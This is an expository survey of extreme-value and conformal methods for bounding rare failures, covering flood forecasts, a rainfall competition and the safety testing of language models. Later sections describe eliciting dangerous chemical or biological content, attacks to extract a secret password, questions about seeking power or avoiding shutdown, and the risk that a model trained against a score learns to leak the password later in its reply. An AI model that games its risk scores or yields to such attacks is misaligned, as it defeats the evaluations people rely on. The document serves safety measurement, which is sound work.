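### Calibrating a chatbot filter on its worst replies

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR to harmful replies from language models. Having people rate the toxicity of replies is expensive. A machine scorer costs less, but its scores may not match human judgement, and the same score can be acceptable in one setting but not in another.

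The method uses the machine score to filter replies and human ratings to set the threshold.

1. The developers generate several replies to each calibration prompt and collect a machine score and a human rating for each.
2. For each possible threshold, they keep the replies with machine scores below it. The prompt's loss is the worst human rating among those replies, or zero if none remain. Raising the threshold can only add replies, so the loss is monotone.
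3. They estimate the CVaR of these losses at each threshold and add a margin for sampling error, which gives an upper confidence bound.
4. They choose the highest threshold for which the bound meets the target there and at every lower threshold.

In use, the system draws replies until one scores below the threshold. The method works for any distortion risk measure, which is a weighted average of the quantiles of the loss. Equal weights on all quantiles give the mean, and equal weights on the top 10% give the 90% CVaR.

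The aim is to use the calibration set to choose a threshold whose true risk meets the target with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This requires no assumption about the language model or the machine scorer. A bad scorer makes the system discard more replies but does not invalidate the bound. The guarantee for the main version holds only in the limit as the number of prompts grows. Two other versions have finite-sample guarantees, based on bounds that hold for all the quantiles at once.

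Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts, with 40 replies to each from Llama 2 7B. They used 60% of the prompts for calibration and the rest for testing. In place of human raters, they used Detoxify, an existing toxicity model, and they used versions of it retrained on a biased sample as machine scorers. The rank correlation between the original model's scores and those of the retrained versions ranged from 0.57 to 0.78.

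The targets for the average loss among the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of prompts ranged from 0.15 to 0.35. All three versions met them. The main version came closest to the target and discarded the fewest replies, and its advantage was larger when the target covered a smaller share of worst prompts. A scorer that agreed better with the "human" ratings also reduced the number of discarded replies.

The worst 10% of about 6,000 calibration prompts is about 600 prompts, so the test had plenty of tail data. It did not include forecasts of failures rarer than any in the test set.

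### Training a model to meet the limit

*Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) answered the open question about CVaR more directly. They fix c in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula using data outside the calibration set. The expression c + max{loss − c, 0}/p is then an ordinary loss for each case, and it is monotone if the original loss is. Conformal risk control limits the average of this new loss, and the CVaR can't be larger than that average.

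This guarantee holds for finite samples, but it treats both the calibration set and the new case as random. The CVaR can therefore exceed the target for a particular calibration set, whereas Chen and colleagues limit the probability of this.

Yeh and colleagues also changed how the model learns. Developers usually calibrate a model after training it, and a strict limit can then make the model nearly useless. In conformal risk training, each training step splits a batch of examples in two. It calibrates the setting on one half and measures performance at that setting on the other. It then adjusts the model to improve that performance, accounting for how the calibrated setting changes with the model. After training, the developers calibrate again on new data.

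The first task was again to mark polyps while limiting the average share of polyp pixels missed, so it did not involve CVaR. The table shows the share of healthy pixels that each approach wrongly marked as polyp.

| Target for missed pixels | Calibration only | Ordinary fine-tuning, then calibration | Conformal risk training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1% | 81.1% | 46.5% |
| 5% | 52.4% | 58.0% | 38.5% |
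| 10% | 25.6% | 29.3% | 15.2% |

All the models missed about as many polyp pixels as the target allowed. The 1% target was hard to meet partly because there were only 400 calibration images. Subtracting the loss cap, B = 1, lowered the limit on their total loss from 401 × 0.01, or about 4, to about 3. The same images were apparently also used to decide when to stop training, in which case the guarantee is not exact.

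The second task did control CVaR. A battery operator forecasts electricity prices for the next 24 hours and decides when to buy and sell. Calibration sets a factor between 0 and 1 that scales all the trades, and the loss is the money lost that day. Yeh and colleagues tested CVaR over the worst 10%, 5% and 1% of days, with three loss targets for each. Every approach kept the CVaR within the target. Conformal risk training improved the average result, mainly profit, by 7.2% to 22.6% over calibration alone, while ordinary fine-tuning for profit did not improve it.

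### When the tail holds ten cases

The 99% CVaR estimated from 1,000 cases averages only the ten largest losses. If the losses follow a power law with ξ = 0.5, the largest accounts for about 28% of the ten's expected total. The 99.9% CVaR estimated from the same cases is the largest loss alone, and under the same power law it is below the true value in 78% of samples.

*Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) bounds the chance of a given estimation error. If the losses have a finite variance, the bound depends on n × p², where n is the number of cases and p is the tail fraction, so a tail fraction ten times smaller requires 100 times as many cases to keep the same bound. Heavier tails require even more, though the actual errors may be smaller than the bound suggests.

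The finite-sample versions from Chen and colleagues use the cap, the largest possible loss, when data are scarce. With 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the simpler version replaces every quantile above about 95.7% with the cap, so its bound on the 99% CVaR equals the cap whatever the ratings are. The ratings can affect that bound only when there are more than 18,000 prompts.

The main version fails in the opposite direction. Once the tail fraction covers less than one case in the calibration set, the estimated sampling error is exactly zero, and the upper confidence bound is the largest loss in the set. If the losses follow a power law with ξ = 0.5 up to some very high cap, the bound for the worst 0.05% would be too low in about 88% of calibration sets of 1,000 prompts, instead of the intended 5%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the tail fraction stays fixed as the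 number of prompts grows.

The bound from Yeh and colleagues stays valid, but at extreme levels it depends mostly on the cap B, the largest possible loss. With 999 calibration cases, their bound on the 99% CVaR is at least the average of ten numbers: the nine largest calibration losses and B. If those nine losses average £5 million and B is £1 billion, the bound is at least £104.5 million. For the 99.9% CVaR, the bound is £1 billion.

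The battery results show the same effect. The task had about 613 calibration days, and the cap was 100 times the scaling factor. For the worst 1% of days and a loss target of 2, the cap limits the battery to about 12% of its planned trades even if no calibration day had a loss. For the worst 10%, the cap imposes no limit. When the tail fraction went from 10% to 1% in the sensitivity tests, the average result fell by about 75% to 79%, depending on the loss target.

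Changing data make the shortage worse. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the filter's threshold after every reply, much as adaptive conformal inference adjusts its level. In tests on the worst 15% of replies, the CVaR stayed close to the target of 0.1 even as toxic replies became more common. A fixed threshold from the 2025 method, calibrated on 1,000 samples, was far too cautious. The new method's guarantee lets the CVaR exceed the target by an amount that shrinks over time. For the worst 1% and losses between 0 and 1, that amount stays above 1 for more than six million rounds, so until then the guarantee excludes no possible CVaR.

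### Losses without an upper limit

A coverage guarantee doesn't require a cap on the river's flow, because a miss counts as 1 however high the water rises. The amount by which the flow exceeds the interval's upper bound, however, has no natural limit. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues includes a classic result by Bahadur and Savage that if outcomes are unbounded, even a confidence interval for the mean must have infinite expected length if it is valid for every distribution.

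The reason is the same as for the spike in the river's flow. Adding a loss of £1 trillion with probability 1 in 100,000 to any distribution of ordinary losses raises the mean by about £10 million and the 99% CVaR by about £1 billion. But there is a 99% chance that 1,000 calibration cases contain no such loss.

A cap set at the largest observed loss may be exceeded by a later one. Yeh and colleagues chose the battery's cap because no loss in their training and validation data exceeded it, so their guarantee depends on future price spikes being no worse than those in the data. A contract or an insurance policy that limits the loss would be a firmer basis for the cap.

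The alternative is to assume a shape for the tail. *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2019) fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses over a threshold u, because an average of so few extreme cases is volatile. If q is the VaR at the required level, then

CVaR ≈ q + (σ + ξ(q − u))/(1 − ξ).

The formula requires ξ to be below 1, since the average loss is infinite when ξ is 1 or more. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) builds on the same approach by correcting the bias caused by a threshold that is too low.

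CVaR is even more sensitive to ξ than the quantile. In the earlier river example, the threshold was 300 cubic metres per second and the scale was 40. With 250 excesses, estimates of ξ could plausibly range from 0.1 to 0.4. Over that range, the 99.99% quantile of the flow rises from 645 to 1,401, and the CVaR, which is the average flow on the days above that quantile, rises from 727 to 2,202.

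## How to test an interval that should almost never fail

The simplest way to test an upper limit is to count how often the outcome exceeds it. At the 90% level, a year of daily forecasts should give about 36 misses, enough to reveal a serious fault quickly. But at the highest level of the Bern flood test, a correct upper limit would be exceeded only 1.4 times in 38 years on average.

If misses are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of misses. If λ = 1.4 for a correct ceiling, that ceiling will have no misses about 25% of the time. A ceiling that fails twice as often as it should will have none 6% of the time, and one that fails three times as often as it should will have none 1.5% of the time.

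In the Bern test, a limit met the 99.99% target if the river exceeded it at most once. A correct limit has a 59% chance of meeting the target, one that fails twice as often as it should has a 23% chance, and one that fails three times as often as it should has an 8% chance. The extreme limits met the target with all five base models, but all five were tested on the same floods, so this is much weaker evidence than five separate tests would be.

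### How many test days a count needs

Suppose the operator wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting a correct ceiling and at least a 95% chance of rejecting a bad one. The table gives the approximate number of independent test days this takes.

| Actual miss rate | Reject at | Misses expected if correct | Days at 99% | Days at 99.9% | Days at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the target | 3 misses | 0.63 | 63 | 630 | 6,300 (17 years) |
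| 3 times the target | 10 misses | 5.2 | 520 | 5,200 | 52,000 (143 years) |
| 2 times the target | 23 misses | 15.7 | 1,570 | 15,700 | 157,000 (430 years) |

The 38 years of data from Bern are therefore enough to detect a 99.99% limit that fails ten times as often as it should, but not one that fails two or three times as often. For a 99.9% limit, where 14 misses are expected, they would detect a doubled miss rate about 90% of the time.

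Clustering makes all these numbers worse, because a flood that lasts three days can cause three misses but is only one event. Healy, Antoniano-Villalobos and colleagues (2026), in *A lightweight framework for characterising extreme precipitation events in climate ensembles*, measured clustering in simulated rainfall. They put two high values in the same cluster if fewer than three lower days separated them, and found an average of 1.686 high days per cluster. If misses at Bern clustered as much, the 1.4 expected misses would come from only 0.83 expected events. A correct ceiling would then have no misses 44% of the time, and a ceiling that fails three times as often as it should would still have none 8% of the time. The 430 years in the table would become about 725.

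Clusters often get smaller as events become more extreme, so the real loss may be smaller. The operator could count floods instead of days, but the coverage guarantee sets only the permitted number of missed days. Converting that number to a number of floods requires estimating how long the misses last.

### Why coverage needs a width beside it

An infinite upper bound is never exceeded, which is why classical conformal prediction had perfect coverage at the two highest levels in the Bern test. A finite bound that is ten times too high will usually have no misses either, and a correct bound will have none a quarter of the time, so counting misses cannot separate the two.

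Any report of coverage at these levels should therefore also give the share of infinite intervals and the typical height of the finite ones, preferably by season. The finite ones can be compared with a constant ceiling that ignores the weather, which Pasche and colleagues plot beside their limits. If the weather-based ceiling is usually higher than the constant one, the forecasts have helped the operator little.

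The quantile loss combines misses and the height of the ceiling in one number, but at extreme levels it depends on very few days. Over the 38 years at Bern, raising a 99.99% ceiling by 100 cubic metres per second adds about 139 to the total loss if there are no misses. Each day on which the flow exceeds the lower ceiling by at least 100 reduces that increase by about 100, however high the flood. A second such day in the 38 years is therefore enough to make the higher ceiling score better than the lower one.

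### Tail calibration

A test can use more data if the forecast is a whole distribution instead of a single upper limit. An extreme quantile model provides the upper part of that distribution, since its fitted tail gives a probability for every flow above the threshold. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) use this to check two things above a high threshold t.

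The first check compares how often outcomes exceed the threshold t with how often the forecasts predicted they would. The operator adds up the forecast probabilities of exceeding t on all the test days and divides the actual number of exceedances by that sum. If the probabilities add up to 20 and the flow exceeded t on 30 days, the ratio is 1.5, and the forecasts underestimated the probability of high flows.

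The second is how far outcomes exceed t. For each outcome y above t, the operator computes

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

where F is that day's forecast probability of staying at or below a value. This is the probability, according to the forecast, that an excess would be no larger than the one that occurred. If the day's forecast excesses are exponential with a scale of 50 and the flow was 60 above t, the value is 1 − e^(−1.2), or 0.70. For good forecasts, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 mean that the forecast tails are too light.

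A forecast is tail calibrated if the ratio approaches 1 and the values become evenly spread as t rises towards the largest possible outcome. With t at the 99% quantile, the Bern test period would provide about 139 outcomes for these checks, whereas a test at 99.99% would have 1.4 expected misses. The checks also avoid the forecaster's dilemma, because they compare each high outcome with the forecast distribution for outcomes above t.

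Ordinary calibration applies the second check to all outcomes, with no threshold, and a forecast can pass it with a badly wrong tail. In an example from Allen and colleagues' paper, the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each day the forecaster puts half the probability in the right place and tosses a coin to decide whether the other half goes one unit too low or one unit too high. The 90% ceiling is then 0.8 on half the days, when it covers 80% of outcomes, and 1.8 on the rest, when it covers 100%, so it covers 90% on average. The errors cancel in the same way at every other level. But outcomes exceed 0.9 on 10% of days, while the forecast probability of exceeding 0.9 is 30% on average.

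Neither check is enough alone. If a forecaster issues, each day, the correct forecast for some other randomly chosen day, the total number of exceedances is right at every threshold. But the highest outcomes tend to fall on days with an ordinary forecast, and they exceed t by far more than that forecast implied. A forecaster can also halve every tail probability and still describe the size of the excesses perfectly.

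Tail calibration, like marginal coverage, is an average over all days, so a forecaster who ignores the weather and always issues the long-run distribution is tail calibrated. Allen and colleagues show that repeating the checks within groups of days with similar conditions reveals this fault, though each group then has fewer extremes.

Allen and colleagues applied the checks to 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. Two statistical corrections of a physical model's forecasts were well calibrated overall. One assumed a logistic distribution, which has a light tail, and the other a generalized extreme value distribution, which can have a heavy one. For rainfall above 10 and 15 mm, the logistic forecasts decisively failed both checks because their tails were too light. Yet they scored about 1% better than the other forecasts on a standard measure of accuracy.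 Allen and colleagues cite a proof that under any proper scoring rule, which rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe, some forecast with the wrong tail scores almost as well as the true distribution.

The heavy-tailed forecasts did much better, though not perfectly. At thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm, the p-values were 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83 for the size of the excesses, and 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04 for their number. These tests treat all the forecasts as independent, but one storm can wet many stations, so the p-values are probably too small. The highest threshold was only about the 99.5% quantile, and about eight outcomes would be left for a test at the 99.99% quantile.

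*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) adds a penalty for poor tail calibration to the training loss. This can improve the forecast's tail wherever there are outcomes to compare it with.

### A rainfall challenge with hidden answers

The EVA2025 Data Challenge, a competition tied to a conference on extreme value analysis, allowed a rare check of extrapolations against later data. The organizers took daily rainfall at 25 grid points from 50 runs of a climate model, each 165 years long, and gave the teams four of the runs. According to *Regression modeling of multivariate precipitation extremes under regular variation* (2026), they hid the location and converted the rainfall to an invented unit, the Leadbetter. *Analysing Extreme Rainfall via a Geometric Framework* (Campbell, Grolmusova and colleagues, 2026) places the grid around Asheville, North Carolina.

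The teams had to estimate how many times per run each of three events occurs:

1. All 25 points exceed 1.7 Leadbetters on the same day.
2. At least six points exceed 5.7 on the same day.
3. At least three points exceed 5 on two or more consecutive days.

In the four runs, the first two events never occurred and the third occurred once.

De Vilmarest and Wintenberger (2025) describe their winning entry in *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing*. They reduced each problem to a single daily series, such as the lowest rainfall among the 25 points. They then fitted an exponential tail (ξ = 0), with a seasonal adjustment, above a high threshold, which they chose using a betting game they invented.

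For each candidate threshold, they simulate as many excesses from the fitted model as the data contain. They then compare the K-th largest simulated value with the K-th largest observed one, then the next larger pair, and so on up to the two maxima. Before each comparison, a bettor with a starting wealth of 1 bets on which value will be larger. The comparison multiplies the bettor's wealth by

1 + b × (simulated value − observed value),

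where b lies between −1/2 and 1/2. It is 0 in the first round and then leans towards whichever side has been winning.

The null hypothesis is that, given the earlier rounds, the two values are equal on average. No bet then has an expected gain, so the wealth is a martingale, a process whose expected next value is its current one. If the wealth cannot become negative, it reaches 20 with probability at most 5%, so reaching 20 would be grounds for rejecting the model. The bettor's wealth grows if the model's largest values are consistently too high or too low. De Vilmarest and Wintenberger preferred the threshold that left the bettor with the least wealth.

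### What the betting game could detect

Most of the tests ran for only three rounds, to concentrate on the very largest values, and three rounds give the bettor little chance to build up wealth. If the simulated value is 0.4 too high every time, the bettor starts with 1 and has 1, 1.04 and 1.12 after the three rounds. With a constant error of 0.5, even a bettor who knew its direction in advance would need 14 rounds to reach 20. That error is very large for the first event, where the largest observed value was 1.53.

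A bettor can also expect to profit against a perfect model, so the 5% limit doesn't strictly apply. If the third-largest simulated value is above the third-largest observed one, the second-largest simulated value will probably be above its observed counterpart too, because it can't be smaller than the third-largest. This happens even under the null hypothesis, when both samples come from the same distribution. The final wealth is better treated as a score for comparing thresholds. De Vilmarest and Wintenberger themselves say that it lacks a clear interpretation and rigorous guarantees, depends heavily on K, varies with the random simulation, and evaluates the model on data used to fit it.

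For the second event, the 99.95% quantile clearly scored best as a threshold, leaving about 120 of the 240,900 days above it. For the first event, the 90% and 99.5% quantiles scored better, but the team chose the 99.9% quantile because its Q–Q plot, which compares the observed values with the model's quantiles, looked better. They estimated 0.12 events per run, while the actual frequency was 0.24. The thresholds they rejected would have given estimates of 0.22 and 0.26.

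They later found that such plots tend to make a correct model look too low at the largest observation, which is the point readers notice most. This happens because the largest of many exponential observations lies, on average, about 0.58 times the scale above the quantile it is plotted against.

This is one modest success for the score. The actual frequency of 0.24 comes from 12 events in 50 runs, which is compatible with underlying rates from about 0.12 to 0.42. Even 8,250 simulated years are too few to estimate the rate of such an event precisely. Winning the challenge is not strong evidence for the betting game either, because the team attributes its win partly to tailoring its submissions to the scoring rules. For example, it submitted intervals of about 92% instead of 95% because the rules rewarded short intervals.

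### Stable estimates and good fits

Other teams given the same four runs reached very different answers. Boulin and Haufs (2025), in *Extrapolating into the Extremes with Minimum Distance Estimation*, fitted the GPD by matching its curve to the observed exceedance frequencies. The table compares their estimates of events per run with those of Healy and colleagues, with 95% intervals in brackets.

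| Event | Healy and colleagues | Boulin and Haufs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 (0.146 to 0.273) | 0.128 (0.019 to 0.238) |
| 2 | 0.072 (0.040 to 0.108) | 0.441 (0.206 to 0.675) |
| 3 | 0.067 (0.035 to 0.105) | 0.314 (0.129 to 0.500) |

The two intervals do not overlap for the second and third events. Healy and colleagues report that their estimates for both events were too low.

Boulin and Haufs chose their thresholds with a stability plot, which shows how the extrapolated estimate changes as the threshold rises. For every event, low thresholds gave large estimates, intermediate ones gave estimates near zero, and high ones gave a fairly flat stretch, over which they averaged. The plot can expose a threshold that is clearly too low, but a flat stretch only means that neighboring thresholds, which share most of their data, give similar estimates. For the first event, the average over the flat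 stretch was about half the actual frequency, and the interval ended just short of 0.24.

Goodness-of-fit plots can reveal a bad estimate, but a better fit doesn't guarantee a better estimate. For Healy and colleagues, the plot looked good for the first event, where the estimate was close, and poor for the second, where it was far too low. When they let the tail index vary by month, the fit for the second event improved, but the estimate rose from 0.072 to more than 0.6, which they considered unrealistic.

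All these checks compare a model with values that have already occurred, so they can't distinguish two tails that agree up to the largest observation but differ beyond it. In the earlier example of a glacial lake that occasionally bursts upstream, most 999-day records contain no burst. The stability plot, the Q–Q plot and the betting game could all show no problem on such a record, and the ceiling would still fail on the day the lake burst.

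## Extreme quantiles in the testing of language models

Developers usually test a language model on hundreds or thousands of prompts before releasing it. Users may then send the model billions of prompts a day. A kind of prompt that occurs once in a million will almost certainly be missing from a test of 1,000 prompts, but it will appear about 1,000 times in a billion.

Suppose a language model gives no harmful reply in a test of 1,000 prompts. With 95% confidence, this rules out only failure rates above 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million prompts. Scoring the prompts by risk doesn't solve the problem, because a conformal upper limit computed from 1,000 scores is finite only if its allowed miss probability is at least 1/1,001. If the test prompts and a million deployment prompts are exchangeable, there is a 99.9% probability that the riskiest prompt is in deployment and not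 in the test.

### Forecasting from the ten riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest test prompts. A language model generates its words partly at random, so a prompt that it refuses once may get a harmful reply on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues use the term elicitation probability, p, for the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability gives developers information about a prompt even if every reply they have seen was harmless.

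They convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, 1% has a score of −1.5, and 99% has a score of 4.6. The scores have no upper limit, so a forecast can keep rising without implying a probability above 100%.

1. The developers measure p for each test prompt and compute its score.
2. They take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The highest of 1,000 scores counts as roughly a one-in-1,000 score, the second highest as two in 1,000, and so on.
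3. They fit a straight line to these ten points, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of its rarity on the other.
4. They extend the line to the rarity they need, such as one in a million, and convert the score there back to a probability.

For example, suppose the line passes through a score of −2.0 at one in 100 and −1.7 at one in 1,000. Each further factor of ten adds 0.3, so the one-in-a-million score is −0.8. These three scores correspond to probabilities of 0.06%, 0.4% and 11%.

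A straight line means that the scores have an exponential tail (ξ = 0). Jones and colleagues motivate this choice by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's loss tends to fall linearly with the logarithm of computing effort. In this analogy, searching through more prompts for a harmful reply resembles putting more effort into training. The assumption that ξ = 0 therefore rests on an unproven intuition, and the forecast depends heavily on it. If ξ were 0.3 in the example, with the same scale at the one-in-100 score, the one-in-a-million probability would be 99%. If ξ were −0.3, it would be 0.7%. The standard error of ξ with ten excesses is about 0.3, so ten scores are too few to determine which value is right.

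### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments covered 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each request. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. To save computing time, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. They forecast three quantities and compared the line's forecasts with those of a log-normal fit, which assumes that the scores of all the test prompts follow a bell curve. The table gives the average error in powers of ten.

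| Forecast quantity | Test prompts | Straight line | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in deployment | 100 to 1,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 100 to 1,000 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For forecasts of the highest probability in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, an error of 1.7 means a factor of about 50, and 2.4 means a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The straight-line error fell from 2.0 with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal error hardly changed.

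Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, and the line underestimated in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Even a perfect estimate would count as an underestimate in 63% of cases, because the line estimates the score that one prompt in n exceeds, and the highest of n prompts is above that score 63% of the time. The line's forecasts were therefore biased upwards more than a comparison with 50%, which Jones and colleagues take as the mark of an unbiased method, would suggest.

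Errors were smaller when the probabilities were larger. In one test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with up to 100,000 different sets of instructions. The average error was 0.06 powers of ten for the line and 0.12 for the log-normal fit. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 full replies per prompt and looked for harmful content anywhere in them, and the error was 0.17.

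Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and their forecasts have no error ranges. They studied deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test and expect the line to extend to billions of prompts, but checking this would cost too much.

### Measuring the risk of one prompt

Forecasts of this kind need accurate elicitation probabilities. The probability of one fixed sentence takes little compute to calculate, but it excludes every other wording of the same harmful reply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of any reply that another model judges harmful.

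They first showed that checking a single reply per request can miss harmful replies. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply in 10,000 random replies each. The figures for Olmo 3 7B were 0.3% and 18%.

Drawing 10,000 replies to every prompt takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, then correct the estimate for this change. Suppose a certain harmful reply has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in 2 in the altered one. Each appearance then counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful reply. If it appears in 250 of 500 samples, the estimate is 250/5,000 divided by 500, or 1 in 10,000. The original model would probably have produced no harmful reply in 500 attempts.

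On the requests they tested, this method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It requires access to the model's internals, and the result depends on the judge. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead sample only from the original model and periodically shift effort towards unfinished replies that look more likely to become harmful.

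These methods produce estimates, whereas *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact confidence interval for a proportion to bound the probability of a harmful reply to a given prompt. A search for likely harmful replies yields useful lower bounds even when that probability is extremely small. These lower bounds can show that a prompt is dangerous, but not that it is safe.

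Comparing such estimators also needs care, because an estimate of zero has infinite error on a logarithmic scale. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a score that stays finite in this case and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

Even a precise estimate of one prompt's risk is a poor guide to the risk of similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the tested model. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about one in 7 million to one in 700 under the riskiest wording.

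The researchers then used 30% of the 7,725 reworded prompts to predict the highest risk among the rest. If a share F of the test prompts has a risk of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is 1 − Fⁿ. The predictions were close, but the random split put different wordings of nearly every request in both groups, so the predictions were hardly tested on new requests. The formula also uses the observed shares without fitting a tail, so for any t above the highest risk among the test prompts, F is 1 and the predicted chance is zero for every n.

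### When the test misses a kind of prompt

A fitted line can extend past the highest observed score, but it can be badly wrong. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the error of the straight-line forecast into three parts.

Part of the forecast error comes from noise, which usually makes the forecast too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 score, but its true rarity, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is about one in 1,800. The fitted line therefore rises too quickly, which may explain some of the upward bias in the 2025 forecasts. Error also comes from a curved tail, which makes forecasts too low if the tail is heavier than exponential and too high if it is lighter.

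The third part makes the forecast too low. It appears when deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks, which can happen even when both sets of prompts come from the same distribution. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, while a deployment of a million prompts contains about ten.

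Schwarzer and Niekum checked the forecasts on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

One proposal is to train the model so that its highest deployment scores are easier to forecast. The method repeatedly splits a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecasts the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. To discourage the model from becoming riskier, the method blocks adjustments that would raise a prompt's score.

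In the main language-model experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret. The most effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not trained on, compared with a factor of less than 6 for ordinary safety training. In a second experiment, where an agent had to avoid traps in a simulated grid, training reduced the error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training did. A gentler version of the training, which barely changed the language model, reduced the error on toxic user prompts by a factor of 3.2.

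Training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk, because the model may learn to leak the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore sampled 8,064 longer replies from a larger version of the model. The untrained version leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained version in none. But the method needs risk scores for a deployment-sized set of prompts during training, so it is most useful when developers later have to make many forecasts from small tests.

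### How many scores it takes to measure a tail

Instead of assuming a straight line, one can estimate ξ. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) sets out a protocol with five checks for such estimates and applies it to the toxicity of replies from four open models. The aim was to find two models with similar toxicity, both on average and among their worst 10% of replies, but different values of ξ. Three apparent effects turned out to be false.

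- **Too few replies.** In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the two values were 0.907 and 0.916.
- **Scores with an upper limit.** The toxicity scores lie between 0 and 1, and many replies from one model scored close to 1. All four models appeared to have heavy tails, with ξ above 0.9, but the GPD did not fit the scores of three of them. After a transformation that removed the upper limit, the fit was adequate above the 99% quantile, and all four estimates lay between −0.18 and 0.
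- **A lucky threshold.** Two models differed significantly in ξ when the threshold was the 97% quantile, but not at any of the four other thresholds.

No pair of models passed all the checks. This is weak evidence that their tails are alike, because only one pair was similar enough in average and worst-case toxicity to compare. Also, 30,000 prompts leave only about 300 replies beyond the 99% threshold, fewer than the protocol's minimum of 500.

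Zhou also gives the sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d in ξ between two models. If both tails are close to exponential, each model needs about 15.7/d² replies above the threshold. With a 95% threshold, detecting a difference of 0.2 takes 7,860 prompts per model, 0.1 takes 31,400, and 0.05 takes 125,600. The protocol's own criteria are stricter and require more prompts. By the same formula, ten scores per model would detect only differences of about 1.25 or more.

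Jones and colleagues use a score that removes the upper limit on probabilities, so their method avoids the second problem. It also avoids the noise from estimating ξ by fixing ξ at zero, but this makes the error larger if that value is wrong.

### Choosing a distribution of prompts

A statement about one prompt in a million is meaningful only if we specify which prompts count and how common each one is. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) construct an artificial distribution of prompts in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Their method, RareTrap, draws random numbers and turns them into text using the vocabulary of a second language model. It needs only the tested model's replies, so that model can be a black box.

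RareTrap approaches the rare behaviour in stages instead of extrapolating. In one run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the behaviour was a reply of at least 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which wastes computing time. The top 10% of the first 1,000 prompts produced replies of at least 878 tokens. The researchers made small random changes to those prompts, keeping only changes that still gave at least 878 tokens, until they again had 1,000 prompts. The top 10% of these reached 1,719 tokens, and the top 10% of the next set, made the same way, reached 8,118. In the fourth and last set, 33.5% reached 20,000. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000.

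This run took 3,700 evaluations. At the same rate, a one-in-a-million behaviour would take about 5,500, while direct sampling would need a million prompts to produce one example on average. But Eshra and colleagues compared their estimates with direct sampling in only four settings. The results generally agreed, but the researchers say they have not validated estimates for much rarer events.

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models and two commercial ones for very long replies. They also tested the open models for endless repetition. The estimated probabilities ranged from nearly 100% to about one in 4,000, and each estimate took 200 to 3,700 evaluations. Using a different model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nvidia model, the estimated probability of a very long reply fell from 55% to 0.9%. The estimates allow comparisons between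 models on the same prompts, but the researchers warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

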